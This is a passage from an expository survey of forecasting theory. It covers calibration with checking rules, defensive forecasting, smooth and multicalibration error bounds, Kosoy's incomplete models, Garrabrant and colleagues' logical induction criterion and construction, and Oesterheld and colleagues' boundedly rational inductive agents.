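To pass every test in a class of efficient tests, a forecaster may need much more computing power than any of the tests uses. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a fast test that reads the outcomes as a number followed by a list of its factors. A forecaster that doesn't know how the outcomes arise can pass it only if it can factor large numbers, which Foster and Vohra thought no efficient algorithm was likely to do.

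### Checking rules

Calibration does not depend on the order of events. If the weather repeats a cycle of two dry days and then two rainy days forever, a constant 0.5 forecast of rain is calibrated. It is also calibrated on odd-numbered days alone and on even-numbered days alone. But it always rains the day after two dry days in a row, so a forecast of 0.5 is badly wrong for that day.

A *checking rule* selects days based on what has happened before, such as "every even-numbered day" or "every day after two dry ones". The learner must be calibrated on the days each rule selects. In the betting version, the gambler bets only when the rule selects the day and the forecast falls in the chosen range.

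Smorodinsky, Vohra and Sandroni (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, prove that a learner can satisfy any countable collection of checking rules at once, with the forecasts divided into countably many ranges, on every sequence of outcomes. Lehrer had already proved this in *Any Inspection is Manipulable* for rules that depend only on past outcomes. A countable collection can include every rule that a computer program can carry out. But Foster and Vohra describe the guarantee as a promise only that, at some distant date, the past forecasts will agree with the past record. Ensuring that forecasts also agree with the future would require satisfying all possible checking rules, of which there are uncountably many.

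### Defensive forecasting

Vovk and colleagues found a way to beat gamblers without randomizing. Suppose that before the learner forecasts, the gambler announces how the stake will depend on the forecast. The stake is a function S(p), and the gain is S(p)(y − p). The only restriction is that S is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the stake jump. The learner then chooses its forecast as follows:

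1. If S(p) = 0 for some p between 0 and 1, forecast that p. The stake is zero, so the gambler gains nothing.
2. If S is positive everywhere, forecast 1. The gain is S(1)(y − 1), which is zero if it rains and negative if it stays dry.
3. If S is negative everywhere, forecast 0. The gain is S(0)y, which is zero if it stays dry and negative if it rains.

These cases cover every possibility, because a continuous function that is positive somewhere and negative somewhere else must be zero in between. So in every round, the gambler's capital stays the same or falls, whatever the outcome.

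A gambler who thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 might stake S(p) = 0.6 − p, betting more the further the forecast p is from 0.6.

| Forecast | Stake | Gain if it rains | Gain if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.04 | 0.16 |

At any forecast other than 0.6, one of the two outcomes makes money for the gambler, and a hostile Nature could choose that outcome. The learner therefore forecasts 0.6. It doesn't need to believe this number or know anything about rain. If the stake were 1.2 − p, which is positive for every possible forecast, the learner would forecast 1.

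Now suppose the stake jumps, so that the gambler bets 1 on rain if the forecast is below 0.6 and 1 against rain if it is 0.6 or higher. No forecast makes the stake zero. If the learner says 0.59 and it rains, the gambler gains 0.41. If the learner says 0.6 and it stays dry, the gambler gains 0.6. If Nature chooses the weather after seeing each forecast, it can let this gambler gain more than 0.4 every round, much as in Dawid's construction. The learner can remove nearly all of this gain by randomizing slightly. If it says 0.599 or 0.6 with equal chances, the gambler's expected gain is ½(y − 0.599) − ½(y − 0.6), which is 0.0005 whether or not it rains.

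One learner can handle many gamblers. Suppose they share a starting capital of 1, with gambler i holding wᵢ, and S(p) is the sum of their stakes. With finitely many gamblers, this sum is continuous if each stake is, so the learner can keep the total capital from ever rising above 1. Since no gambler is in debt, none can hold more than the total, so gambler i never multiplies its starting share by more than 1/wᵢ. For example, suppose 100 narrow ranges cover the possible forecasts, and each range has two gamblers, one betting on rain and one betting against it, with equal shares and ε = 0.01. Their stakes must fade out gradually at the edges of each range to stay continuous. By the earlier bound with C = 200, after about 100,000 forecasts in a range, the average forecast there is within roughly 0.015 of the frequency of rain.

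Dawid's sequence doesn't refute this. On that sequence, the learner's forecasts approach 0.5, sometimes from just below and sometimes from just above. It rains after the slightly lower forecasts and not after the slightly higher ones, but a gambler whose stake varies continuously with the forecast must bet almost the same way on both as the forecasts converge. Vovk and colleagues point out that an observer who can measure the forecasts only to finite precision would not detect the failure either.

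The quality of the forecasts depends on the gamblers. Suppose there are only two, who ignore the forecast and test whether it rains more or less often than predicted overall. The learner can then forecast 1 whenever it has rained more than predicted so far, and 0 whenever it has rained less. Its predicted total of rainy days is never off by more than one, but its forecasts are worthless. The method looks more sensible when there are gamblers for each range of forecasts. A simplified version, K29, picks a forecast p at which the past errors cancel, giving the most weight to days when the forecast was close to p. Vovk and colleagues ran it on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. They fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, while Laplace's rule would still be near 0.25 after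 all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, K29's forecasts rose again but paused around 0.5.

According to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), Leonid Levin had essentially introduced the continuous version of defensive forecasting before the method had that name, and Kakade and Foster later rediscovered it, as did Takemura and colleagues. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe the method as deriving predictions by correcting past mistakes, and find it considerably simpler than the alternatives.

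### How fast the error shrinks

The usual measure of miscalibration is the absolute difference between the number of rainy days and the number the forecasts implied, summed over all forecast values. A learner who says 0.9 on 1,000 days, of which 600 are rainy, has an error of 300, or 0.3 per day. The smallest error that a randomized learner can guarantee against every opponent has been an open question since 1998.

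Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, explains why the classical error bound grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds. If the learner uses m different forecast values, chance fluctuations contribute an error of about √(mT), and rounding contributes about T/m. For a million rounds, the two are equal when m is 100, and each is about 10,000.

*Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to improve the exponent 2/3. It relates the problem to a board game. One player points to an empty cell in a row. The second player puts a plus or a minus there, and may erase minuses to its left and pluses to its right. A sign that is never erased corresponds roughly to a forecast value with an uncorrected error. A good strategy for the second player gives a learner an exponent slightly below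 2/3, though Dagan and colleagues didn't say by how much. They also proved that no learner can get the exponent below 0.54389.

*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the upper bound on the error for a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500, while the lower bound is about 1,800. Like the minimax proof above, the argument doesn't yield an efficient algorithm. Zhang gives a polynomial-time algorithm with an exponent below 2/3, but its running time grows like T^(7/2) log T, and T^(7/2) alone is 10^21 for a million rounds.

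The gap closes if we restrict the gamblers to continuous stakes. Ji and Gu (2026) point out in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that tiny changes in the forecasts can greatly change the usual calibration error. If half of T days are rainy, a constant forecast of 0.5 has zero error. Changing each forecast by a different, tiny amount gives every day its own forecast value and raises the error to about T/2. *Smooth calibration error* avoids this jump by considering only gamblers whose stake is a fixed function of the forecast, lies between −1 and 1, and changes by no more than the forecast does. It is the largest total gain any such gambler can make over the T days. Ji and Gu prove that the best achievable smooth calibration error grows exactly like √T.

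To prove the lower bound, Ji and Gu make the chance of rain rise when it has rained more than predicted so far, and fall when it has rained less. To cancel its errors, the learner then has to make forecasts even further from 0.5, and a gambler with stake ½ − p profits from those. A fair coin would not give this bound, because the learner could shift its forecasts slightly to cancel past errors and keep the smooth error far below √T. A deterministic learner can match the √T rate. Ji and Gu cite an algorithm whose forecasts, on every sequence, differ by at most 2√T + 1 in total from some perfectly calibrated sequence of forecasts, or about 0.002 per round over a million rounds.

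### Groups and distinguishers

A gambler can also use information about each case. Suppose a model assigns each of 1,000 patients a 30% risk of an illness, and 300 of them fall ill, so the model is calibrated. But if 200 of the 300 come from one half of the patients, the true rates are 40% in that half and 20% in the other. A gambler who bets on illness in the first half and against it in the second will profit.

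*Multicalibration* rules this out. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) defines perfect multicalibration as calibration in several subpopulations simultaneously. The groups may overlap, so a patient can count as a woman, as a smoker and as a woman who smokes. Dagan and colleagues note that the idea has become a fairness criterion for algorithms that classify people. Its strength depends on the list of groups, which serves as the hypothesis class, because groups left off the list are not protected.

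Cynthia Dwork and colleagues generalized the idea in 2021 under the name *outcome indistinguishability*. A *distinguisher* is a program that receives a description of a person, the forecast p, and an outcome, then accepts or rejects. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of tossing a coin that comes up 1 with probability p. The forecasts are good enough if every distinguisher in the class accepts real and simulated outcomes almost equally often. In the example, one distinguisher accepts whenever a patient from the first half falls ill. It accepts 200 of the 1,000 real cases but about 150 of the simulated ones, so the model fails unless we tolerate a difference of five percentage points.

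A short calculation turns any distinguisher into a gambler. Write A(1) for 1 if it accepts this person with outcome 1 and for 0 if it rejects, and define A(0) similarly. With the real outcome y, its verdict is A(0) + y(A(1) − A(0)). With a simulated outcome, its average verdict is the same expression with p in place of y. The difference is

(A(1) − A(0))(y − p),

which is the gain of a gambler with stake A(1) − A(0). This is one way to understand the close relationship that Perdomo and Recht find between defensive forecasting and outcome indistinguishability, although the original definition concerns people drawn from a population, not a series of rounds.

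The distinguishers in the class are efficient programs, so a forecast of 0.5 for a remote digit of pi is acceptable if none of them can tell such digits from coin tosses.

### Hypotheses about part of what happens

An expert has to forecast everything, even if its hypothesis concerns only one aspect of the world. Suppose bits arrive in pairs. The second bit of each pair copies the first, but the first bits come from a process too complicated for any hypothesis in the class to describe. Since no hypothesis in the class describes the whole sequence correctly, a Bayesian mixture is not guaranteed to learn the copying rule, even though the rule is simple.

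A gambler can skip rounds it has no opinion about. If the learner assigns probability 0.5 to the second bit matching the first, the gambler pays 0.5 for a ticket that always pays 1. The learner can limit this gambler's profits only if its probability of a match approaches 1.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) develops this into a general theory. An *incomplete model* is a set of probability distributions over whole sequences that also contains every mixture of its members. For the pairs of bits, the incomplete model is the set of all distributions under which the second bit always matches the first. Another of Kosoy's examples has three possible observations and requires only that each have a probability of at least 0.1. That model would fit any process observed through a sensor that gives a random reading 30% of the time.

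Kosoy proves that for any countable class of incomplete models, there is a learner whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to every model that is in the class and contains the true distribution. The measure of distance can give less weight to observations further in the future. Several models can be true at once, and the learner then learns all of them. An adversary may choose the true distribution within these models, and may even react to the forecasts.

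The proof again uses gamblers. If the learner's forecast lies outside an incomplete model, a geometric argument shows that some bet is fair according to the forecast but has a positive expected gain under every distribution in the model. A gambler for that model makes such bets when they are available. Bets on distant events may take a long time to settle, so the gambler waits until earlier bets are nearly settled before making new ones, to limit its possible losses. The learner combines all the gamblers into one and looks for a forecast at which the combined bet can't win.

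A forecast is now a distribution over infinite sequences, not a number between 0 and 1, so the learner can't look for the point where a curve crosses zero. Kosoy uses a more general fixed-point theorem instead. *Predictions as statements and decisions* recounts that Takemura extended defensive forecasting beyond two outcomes in 2004, but only for one outcome at a time. Kosoy drew more directly on the market of Garrabrant and colleagues, in which traders bet on logical sentences. Kosoy's theorem shows that partial hypotheses can be learned. But Kosoy doesn't consider computation, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't show that an agent with limited resources could learn them.

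## Traders: prices for logical claims that cannot be exploited

The gamblers of the previous section mostly bet on one event per round and learn the outcome before the next round begins. But the proof that settles a mathematical claim may take years to appear, or may not exist, and many open claims are logically connected. The *logical induction criterion* of Garrabrant and colleagues extends the gambling test to this setting. It replaces gamblers with traders, who can buy and sell shares in any number of claims and hold them as long as they like.

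### Prices, proofs and worlds

In each round, now called a day, the learner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As with the tickets in the Dutch book argument, a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the learner's probability for the sentence.

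Proofs come from a *deductive process*, a program that each day outputs a finite list of accepted sentences and never withdraws one. In the main example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest picturing the process as mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a shared database. The learner should price sentences sensibly long before the process outputs them.

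Some sentences never appear on the list, and neither do their negations, so we can't value a trader's shares only by what they eventually pay. The criterion instead values them using *worlds*. A world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it labels every sentence on that day's list true. A plausible world can therefore label 7 + 5 = 13 true until the list rules that out. Plausible worlds are close to what Hacking calls personally possible worlds.

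A trader's *worth* in a world is its cash, which may be negative, plus $1 for each share it holds in a sentence that is true in that world, minus $1 for each share in a true sentence that it has sold without owning. A trader *exploits* the learner if its worth, over all days and the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A *logical inductor* is a learner that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

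For example, suppose the learner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence first appears on the list on day 100. Before then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and the trader's shares are worthless in those worlds.

| Day | Total spent | Lowest plausible worth | Highest plausible worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
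| 99 | $49.50 | −$49.50 | $49.50 |
| 100 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

The trader never risks more than $49.50, and its worth grows by 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the learner. If the list never settled the sentence, the trader's lowest plausible worth would keep falling by 50 cents a day, so the criterion would not count it as an exploiter.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total, and "A or B" later appears on the list. At least one of the two is now true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

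Each day a trader supplies a formula that gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a function of all the prices so far, including that day's. The formula must be continuous, like the stakes in defensive forecasting. The time an efficiently computable trader takes to write out the formula for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

One such trader compares the price of A with the price of "not not A". It buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one. That number equals the price difference in dollars. If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, it trades 0.1 share of each and gains one cent in every world. It does not need information about whether A is true or what A means. Garrabrant and colleagues think their approach works partly because each trader can contribute one small piece of logical knowledge.

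### Building the prices

They prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm with three parts: a market maker, a budgeter and a trading firm.

The market maker deals with a single trader, whose formula it can read before posting prices. If there were only one sentence to price, it could look for a price at which the trader's order is zero, as in defensive forecasting. With several sentences, the order for each may depend on the prices of all the others. One rule for adjusting a list of prices adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The trader's formula is continuous, so the rule is too, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader orders nothing, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither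 trade can make money in any world.

Suppose the trader uses only the fact that exactly one of A and "not A" is true. At prices p and q for these claims, it buys 1 − p − q shares of each, or sells if that number is negative. When both cost 30 cents, it pays 24 cents for 0.4 shares of each, which together are worth 40 cents in every world. The rule then raises both prices to 70 cents. At those prices, the trader sells 0.4 shares of each, and the rule lowers both prices back to 30 cents. Repeating the rule from these prices therefore never reaches a fixed point, although there are many, including 50 and 50 cents, or 90 and 10. The market maker instead tries lists of fractions as prices until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gain therefore can't exceed ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1.

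Adding up all the traders' orders and treating the sum as one trader doesn't protect the learner from every trader. If one trader gained $1 a day while another lost $1 a day, the sum would gain nothing, and the market maker would accept the prices even though the first trader was exploiting them.

The budgeter prevents this by limiting each trader's losses. Suppose a trader has a budget of $10 and has already lost $7 in some plausible world. If its next order could lose another $6 in that world, the budgeter halves the order and cancels all the trader's orders from the next day on. If a trader's losses stay below its budget in every plausible world, the budgeter leaves its orders unchanged.

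The trading firm then combines the traders. It lists them by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, ignoring any program that doesn't produce a valid formula in time. The list includes every efficiently computable trader. Trader k starts on day k. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader will need, so the firm runs a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget b, scaling that copy's orders by 2^(−k−b). Each copy can then lose at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars of the firm's money. These amounts add up to $2, so the firm can lose at most $2 in total.

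Each day, the market maker posts prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. If some trader exploited these prices, one of its copies would too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2, so it would also exploit the prices. But the market maker keeps the firm's total gains to at most $1, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices.

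By the same argument, no copy can gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of $10, that limit is about $3.1 million, so the learner could go on making expensive mistakes for a very long time. The learner also needs far more computing time than any of the traders, since it has to run them all. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that the way the algorithm revises its probabilities also isn't very transparent.

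### Limiting prices

Proofs that a logical inductor has some desirable property typically describe a trader that would profit if the inductor lacked it. Theorems proved this way hold for every logical inductor, not just the one constructed above.

The simplest example is that prices converge. Suppose the price of some sentence falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. To profit while keeping its orders continuous, a trader can start buying a share at 45 cents and finish by 40, then start selling it at 55 and finish by 60. It gains at least 10 cents each cycle. The trader must never hold more than one share. If it bought 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, it would profit from every completed cycle, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the learner.

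Similar traders force the limiting prices to obey the rules of probability. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the theorem to appear on the list and then buy a share every day, gaining about 10 cents each time. If A and B can't both be true, but the price of "A or B" stayed below the price of A plus the price of B, a trader could profit by buying a share of "A or B" and selling a share each of A and B.

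Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute end up with prices strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence approached zero. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, the next for at most 25 cents, the next for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, and never spend more than $1. Because the axioms don't refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which every share is worth $1, so the trader's highest plausible worth grows without limit. The trader may never collect any money, and it counts as an exploiter only because the criterion considers the most favorable plausible world when it values unsettled shares.

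Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the logarithmic loss of the limiting prices exceeds that of Solomonoff's predictor by at most a constant. The result applies when the language includes an infinite sequence of symbols, each of which may be true or false, and the axioms say nothing about them. The limiting price of any finite pattern of truth values for these symbols is then at least a fixed fraction of the probability Solomonoff's predictor gives it.

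### Learning faster than proofs arrive

A learner can eventually be right about every theorem just by pricing each sentence at zero and raising the price to $1 when a proof appears. Logical inductors can do much better when the theorems follow a pattern.

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this in general. For each particular n, one can still prove "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" by running the program. Suppose this proof appears on day 10^n. The sentence is easy to write down, so a trader can buy a share in the nth sentence on day n if the price is below 95 cents. It waits for the proof, gains at least 5 cents, and only then buys the next underpriced share, so it never risks more than $1. If the learner priced new sentences below 95 cents infinitely often, the trader's gains would grow without limit, and it would exploit the learner.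 The same holds for any other threshold below $1, so the learner's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, although the proof is still almost 10^n days away.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest. But the trader in the proof may profit extremely slowly. If it bought its first share on day 1, its next purchases might come on day 10, day ten billion, and a day whose number has about ten billion digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader could profit sooner, but the theorem gives no bound on how long the learner's prices take to improve.

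The learner's prices also come to reflect logical relationships between claims it can't yet decide. For large enough n, the prices on day n of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" for input n must add up to about $1. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying or selling all three together.

Suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Then for each n it is a theorem that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols. By the result about theorems, the learner's price for this sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. But the axioms neither prove nor refute the unrestricted sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so its price converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1.

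### Digits of pi

Other sequences of claims, such as claims about remote digits of pi, may have no usable pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence *pseudorandom* with frequency p if every selection rule in a certain class picks out claims that are true with long-run frequency p. These rules resemble the checking rules used to test calibration, but they must be efficiently computable and may depend continuously on the learner's prices.

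Suppose the claims that certain digits of pi are 7s are pseudorandom with frequency 10%, and the positions of those digits grow so fast that the learner can't compute the nth digit by day n. If the learner priced the claims below 9 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days. Its purchases would amount to a selection rule, so about 10% of its shares would pay off, and it would gain at least a cent per share on average. To limit its possible losses, it would never hold more than one unsettled share in total. If the price stayed too high, a trader could profit by selling, as in the earlier example of a ticket priced at 20 cents. The price of the nth claim on day n therefore approaches 10 cents. The theorem assumes, but doesn't prove, that the digits are pseudorandom in this sense.

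In some sequences, the frequency of true claims never settles. Suppose the first claim is that a certain remote digit is even. Each of the next ten claims is that a second digit is even, each of the next 100 that a third is, each of the next 1,000 that a fourth is, and so on. If the digits are unpredictable, 50 cents is a reasonable price for every claim. But if the third digit is even, at least 100 of the first 111 claims are true, and if the fourth is odd, at most 111 of the first 1,111 are. A learner who prices every claim at 50 cents will look badly calibrated most of the time.

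Garrabrant and colleagues handle this by considering only selection rules that put limited weight on new claims while earlier ones remain unsettled. With this weaker definition of pseudorandomness, they prove that the price still approaches 50 cents. Their general result on calibration is more modest. Among claims priced near 80 cents, the frequency of true ones must keep returning to about 80%, but it may never settle there.

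### Claims about the learner's own prices

A language that can describe computer programs can also describe the learner's algorithm. A method of Gödel's then gives a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the learner prices it at 70 cents, the sentence is true, and buyers gain 30 cents a share. If the learner prices it at 80 cents or more, the sentence is false, and sellers keep the whole price.

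This is Dawid's sequence with 0.8 in place of 0.5, and continuity solves the problem here too. If the price were below 79 cents infinitely often, a trader who bought on those days would gain at least 21 cents each time. If it were above 81 cents infinitely often, a trader who sold on those days would gain even more. The price on day n therefore approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficiently computable trader can profit from guessing whether it will be above or below 80 cents.

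Traders can also profit from predictable price changes. If tomorrow's price will foreseeably be higher than today's, a trader can buy today and sell tomorrow. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to price claims at what it expects their later prices to be. It also learns to trust those later prices. Roughly, on the assumption that a claim will later cost more than 95 cents, the inductor's current probability for the claim is at least 95%. The precise theorem uses a gradual threshold because it would be false with a sharp one. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its later price is below 50 cents, it is certainly false on the assumption that its later price will be 50 cents or more.

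### What the criterion leaves open

The criterion permits any mistake that the learner doesn't keep repeating. If a logical inductor priced every sentence at zero on day 23 but priced them as usual on every other day, it would still be a logical inductor. The theory also provides no way to make the learner concentrate on a particular conjecture.

Unexploitable prices also don't guarantee sensible reasoning from false assumptions. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved, mathematicians could give reasonable answers about what would follow if it were false. But the limiting price of "Fermat's last theorem is false" is zero, and calculating probabilities conditional on that claim normally requires dividing by its price. This matters when an agent has to evaluate actions it won't take, which the section on untaken actions covers.

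More strangely, a learner that posted a logical inductor's limiting prices every day from the start would be exploitable and so fail the criterion, even though one might expect those prices to be the best of all.

To see why, take again the endless sequence of symbols about which the axioms say nothing. The first ten symbols can be true or false in 1,024 patterns. The limiting prices of these patterns add up to $1, so at least one pattern costs no more than a tenth of a cent, and $1 buys at least 1,024 shares of it. Suppose a trader buys $1 worth of one pattern each day, sells the shares back the next day at the same price, and works through all the patterns of every length this way. Its worth never falls below −$1, but while it holds the cheapest pattern of 20 symbols, it is worth more than $1 million in a plausible world where that pattern is true. Longer patterns raise this figure without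 limit, even though the trader only gets its own dollar back each time. Against a real logical inductor, whose prices are still moving, the same trader would have to lose an unlimited amount by reselling its shares for less than it paid.

It seems unreasonable to fault the learner for this. One fix could be to ignore gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero. Another could be to require that the trader's worth in some world grow toward infinity, instead of only reaching new highs now and then. The second fix probably doesn't help, because a more patient trader could buy and hold a series of ever cheaper shares that all pay off in the same world.

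Abram Demski, who worked with Oesterheld on bounded inductive rationality, finds the result puzzling but far from damning. Demski recalls an unpublished theorem, mostly due to Sam Eisenstat, about a weaker criterion that the constant limiting prices do satisfy. Any method of setting prices that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process, the theorem says, also meets the original one. If this is right, weakening the criterion would admit new methods only if they were tailored to particular deductive processes, which Demski regards as foreknowledge, not induction. Demski thinks the criterion should have required success with every deductive process from the beginning.

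Averaging two logical inductors can also produce an exploitable learner. For any logical inductor and each day n, there is a sentence that is true exactly if the inductor's price for it on day n is below 50 cents. The inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. A second logical inductor can protect itself against a larger class of traders, including some with enough time to compute the first one's prices. Its prices must approach $1 for the true sentences and zero for the false ones. The average of the two prices is then about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one. A trader can tell from this average which sentences are true, so it can buy at 75 cents and sell at 25, gaining about 25 cents each time without any difficult computation. By contrast, any average of two ordinary probability distributions obeys the probability rules.

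### Bets that no proof will settle

A logical inductor gives prices to sentences that the axioms can't decide, but shares in those sentences never pay. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose a market in which such shares can pay. Some claims are easy to bet on even without a settlement date. If "Bob will die" is true, we'll eventually find out, so a share can pay $1 when Bob dies. A share in "Bob is immortal" can pay $1 immediately, provided the holder returns the money if Bob dies. But observation and calculation may never settle a claim of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, …".

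Checking such claims only for numbers up to some limit can give the wrong answer however high the limit is. For example, "Some whole number is at least as large as every whole number" is false, but it is true if we consider only the numbers up to 100, or up to any other limit. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule can converge to the right value for every sentence once the language allows four alternating quantifiers ("there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that for every w").

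Their solution is to have traders bet on a game between a Verifier and a Falsifier. For a "there is" claim, the Verifier picks a finite set of numbers to try. For a "for every" claim, the Falsifier picks a finite set of possible counterexamples. They continue until only a calculation remains, and its result decides who wins $1. In the example about the largest number, the Falsifier can always win by naming a number larger than all of the Verifier's. The price of a sentence is what traders will pay to play as its Verifier, so each trader needs a strategy for both the game and trading.

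Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that the price of every sentence converges. The limit is $1 if some computable strategy for the Verifier beats every computable strategy for the Falsifier, and $0 if the roles are reversed. But a claim can be true even though no program can find the numbers the Verifier needs, and the theorem doesn't determine where the price of such a claim settles.

They define exploitation by a trader's cash alone, so a trader who buys unlikely patterns and sells them back at the same price would not count as an exploiter. They also make three criticisms of logical induction. One is that it depends on a particular set of axioms, with no explanation of why we should trust them. They would prefer an answer like "because formal theories make a lot of money on the market". This criticism is fair, since a logical inductor takes everything on the deductive process's list as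 true. Another is that logical induction can't readily be extended beyond formal logic. Garrabrant and colleagues had suggested applying it to other data, such as the bits of a webcam image, but left the idea for future work.

If the axioms include those of first-order logic, the limiting price of "there is an x with property P" can't be lower than that of any instance. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's remaining criticism, that logical induction doesn't relate the general claim to its instances, is therefore too strong. Logical induction may still lack the converse, that the price of the general claim should be no higher than the limit of the prices of longer and longer disjunctions of instances. They show that their own prices can't always meet this condition either. They also point out that prices in a real market would depend on how much computation each side needs to find good moves.

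## Bidders: testing hypotheses that promise high rewards

A learner can check a rain forecast without relying on it, but it often has to follow advice to find out whether the advice was good. In an interview with Filan (2023), Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of advice to exercise more, which nobody can evaluate by ignoring it. Exp4 deals with this problem by choosing at random and estimating the rewards it didn't see. The *boundedly rational inductive agent* of Oesterheld and colleagues needs neither step. It treats competing hypotheses as bidders and compares the rewards they promise with the rewards it actually received, so it never has to estimate the reward for another action.

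In each round t, the theory defines a reward rₜ, between 0 and 1, only for the option that the learner picks. Unlike the machines that the gambler doesn't play in the slot-machine problem, the untaken options have no defined rewards, so the learner's regret is undefined. Leaving those rewards undefined allows for problems in which a reward depends on a prediction of the learner's own choice, which the section on untaken actions covers. The learner aims only for the current round's reward.

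The learner announces an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get, along with its choice. A bidder recommends an option and promises a reward pₜ, also between 0 and 1. For example, a chess adviser might recommend moving a knight and promise 0.6, meaning a 60% chance of winning.

### The two conditions

The learner must not overestimate its rewards in the long-run average. Its total overestimation after T rounds is

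(e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T).

For any margin ε above zero, this total divided by T must stay at or below ε from some round onward. Underestimating is allowed.

The other condition is coverage, which needs three definitions:

- The learner *rejects* a bidder in round t if pₜ > eₜ, so that the bidder promises more than the learner expects.
- A *test set* for a bidder is a set of rounds in which the learner took the option that the bidder recommended.
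- The bidder's *record* after T rounds is the sum of rₜ − pₜ over the rounds in its test set so far. A negative record means that the rewards fell short of the promises.

The learner *covers* a bidder if it rejects that bidder in only finitely many rounds, or if the bidder's record at the rounds of rejection goes to minus infinity. A boundedly rational inductive agent covers every bidder in the class and doesn't overestimate.

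Either condition is easy to meet by itself. A learner that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 never rejects a bidder, so it covers them all without testing any. To meet both conditions, a learner has to receive rewards that justify its high estimates, and when its estimates are low, it has to test the bidders that promise more.

Because the record is a running total, a bad start doesn't rule a bidder out. Suppose a bidder falls 10 points short over its first 20 tests and then earns exactly what it promises. Its record stays at −10 however often the learner tests it, so the learner can't keep rejecting it forever.

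A bidder can also sit out a round by promising 0, since no estimate is lower. It can therefore specialize in a kind of decision that comes up once every 10,000 rounds. Oesterheld told Filan that the traders of logical induction can also specialize like this, whereas a learner that minimizes regret generally only learns which expert is best overall.

### The digits of pi, one condition at a time

To show how the conditions work together, Oesterheld and colleagues return to the repeated bet on unpredictable binary digits of pi, but now let the sure amount xₜ vary. Suppose xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. The sensible policy is to take the digit when xₜ is 0.3 and the sure amount when it is 0.6, which earns 0.55 per round on average.

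If we require only that the learner not overestimate its reward, it can choose arbitrarily badly. For example, it could take the sure amount when that is 0.3 and the digit when the sure amount is 0.6. Its reward would average 0.4, and it would meet the requirement as long as its estimates also averaged 0.4.

If the class also contains a bidder that always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly xₜ, that bidder's record is 0 on any test set, because the reward always equals the promise. The learner can therefore reject it only finitely many times, so from some round onward eₜ is at least xₜ. Since the learner's rewards must keep up with its estimates on average, it has to earn at least 0.45 per round, which it could do by taking the sure amount every time.

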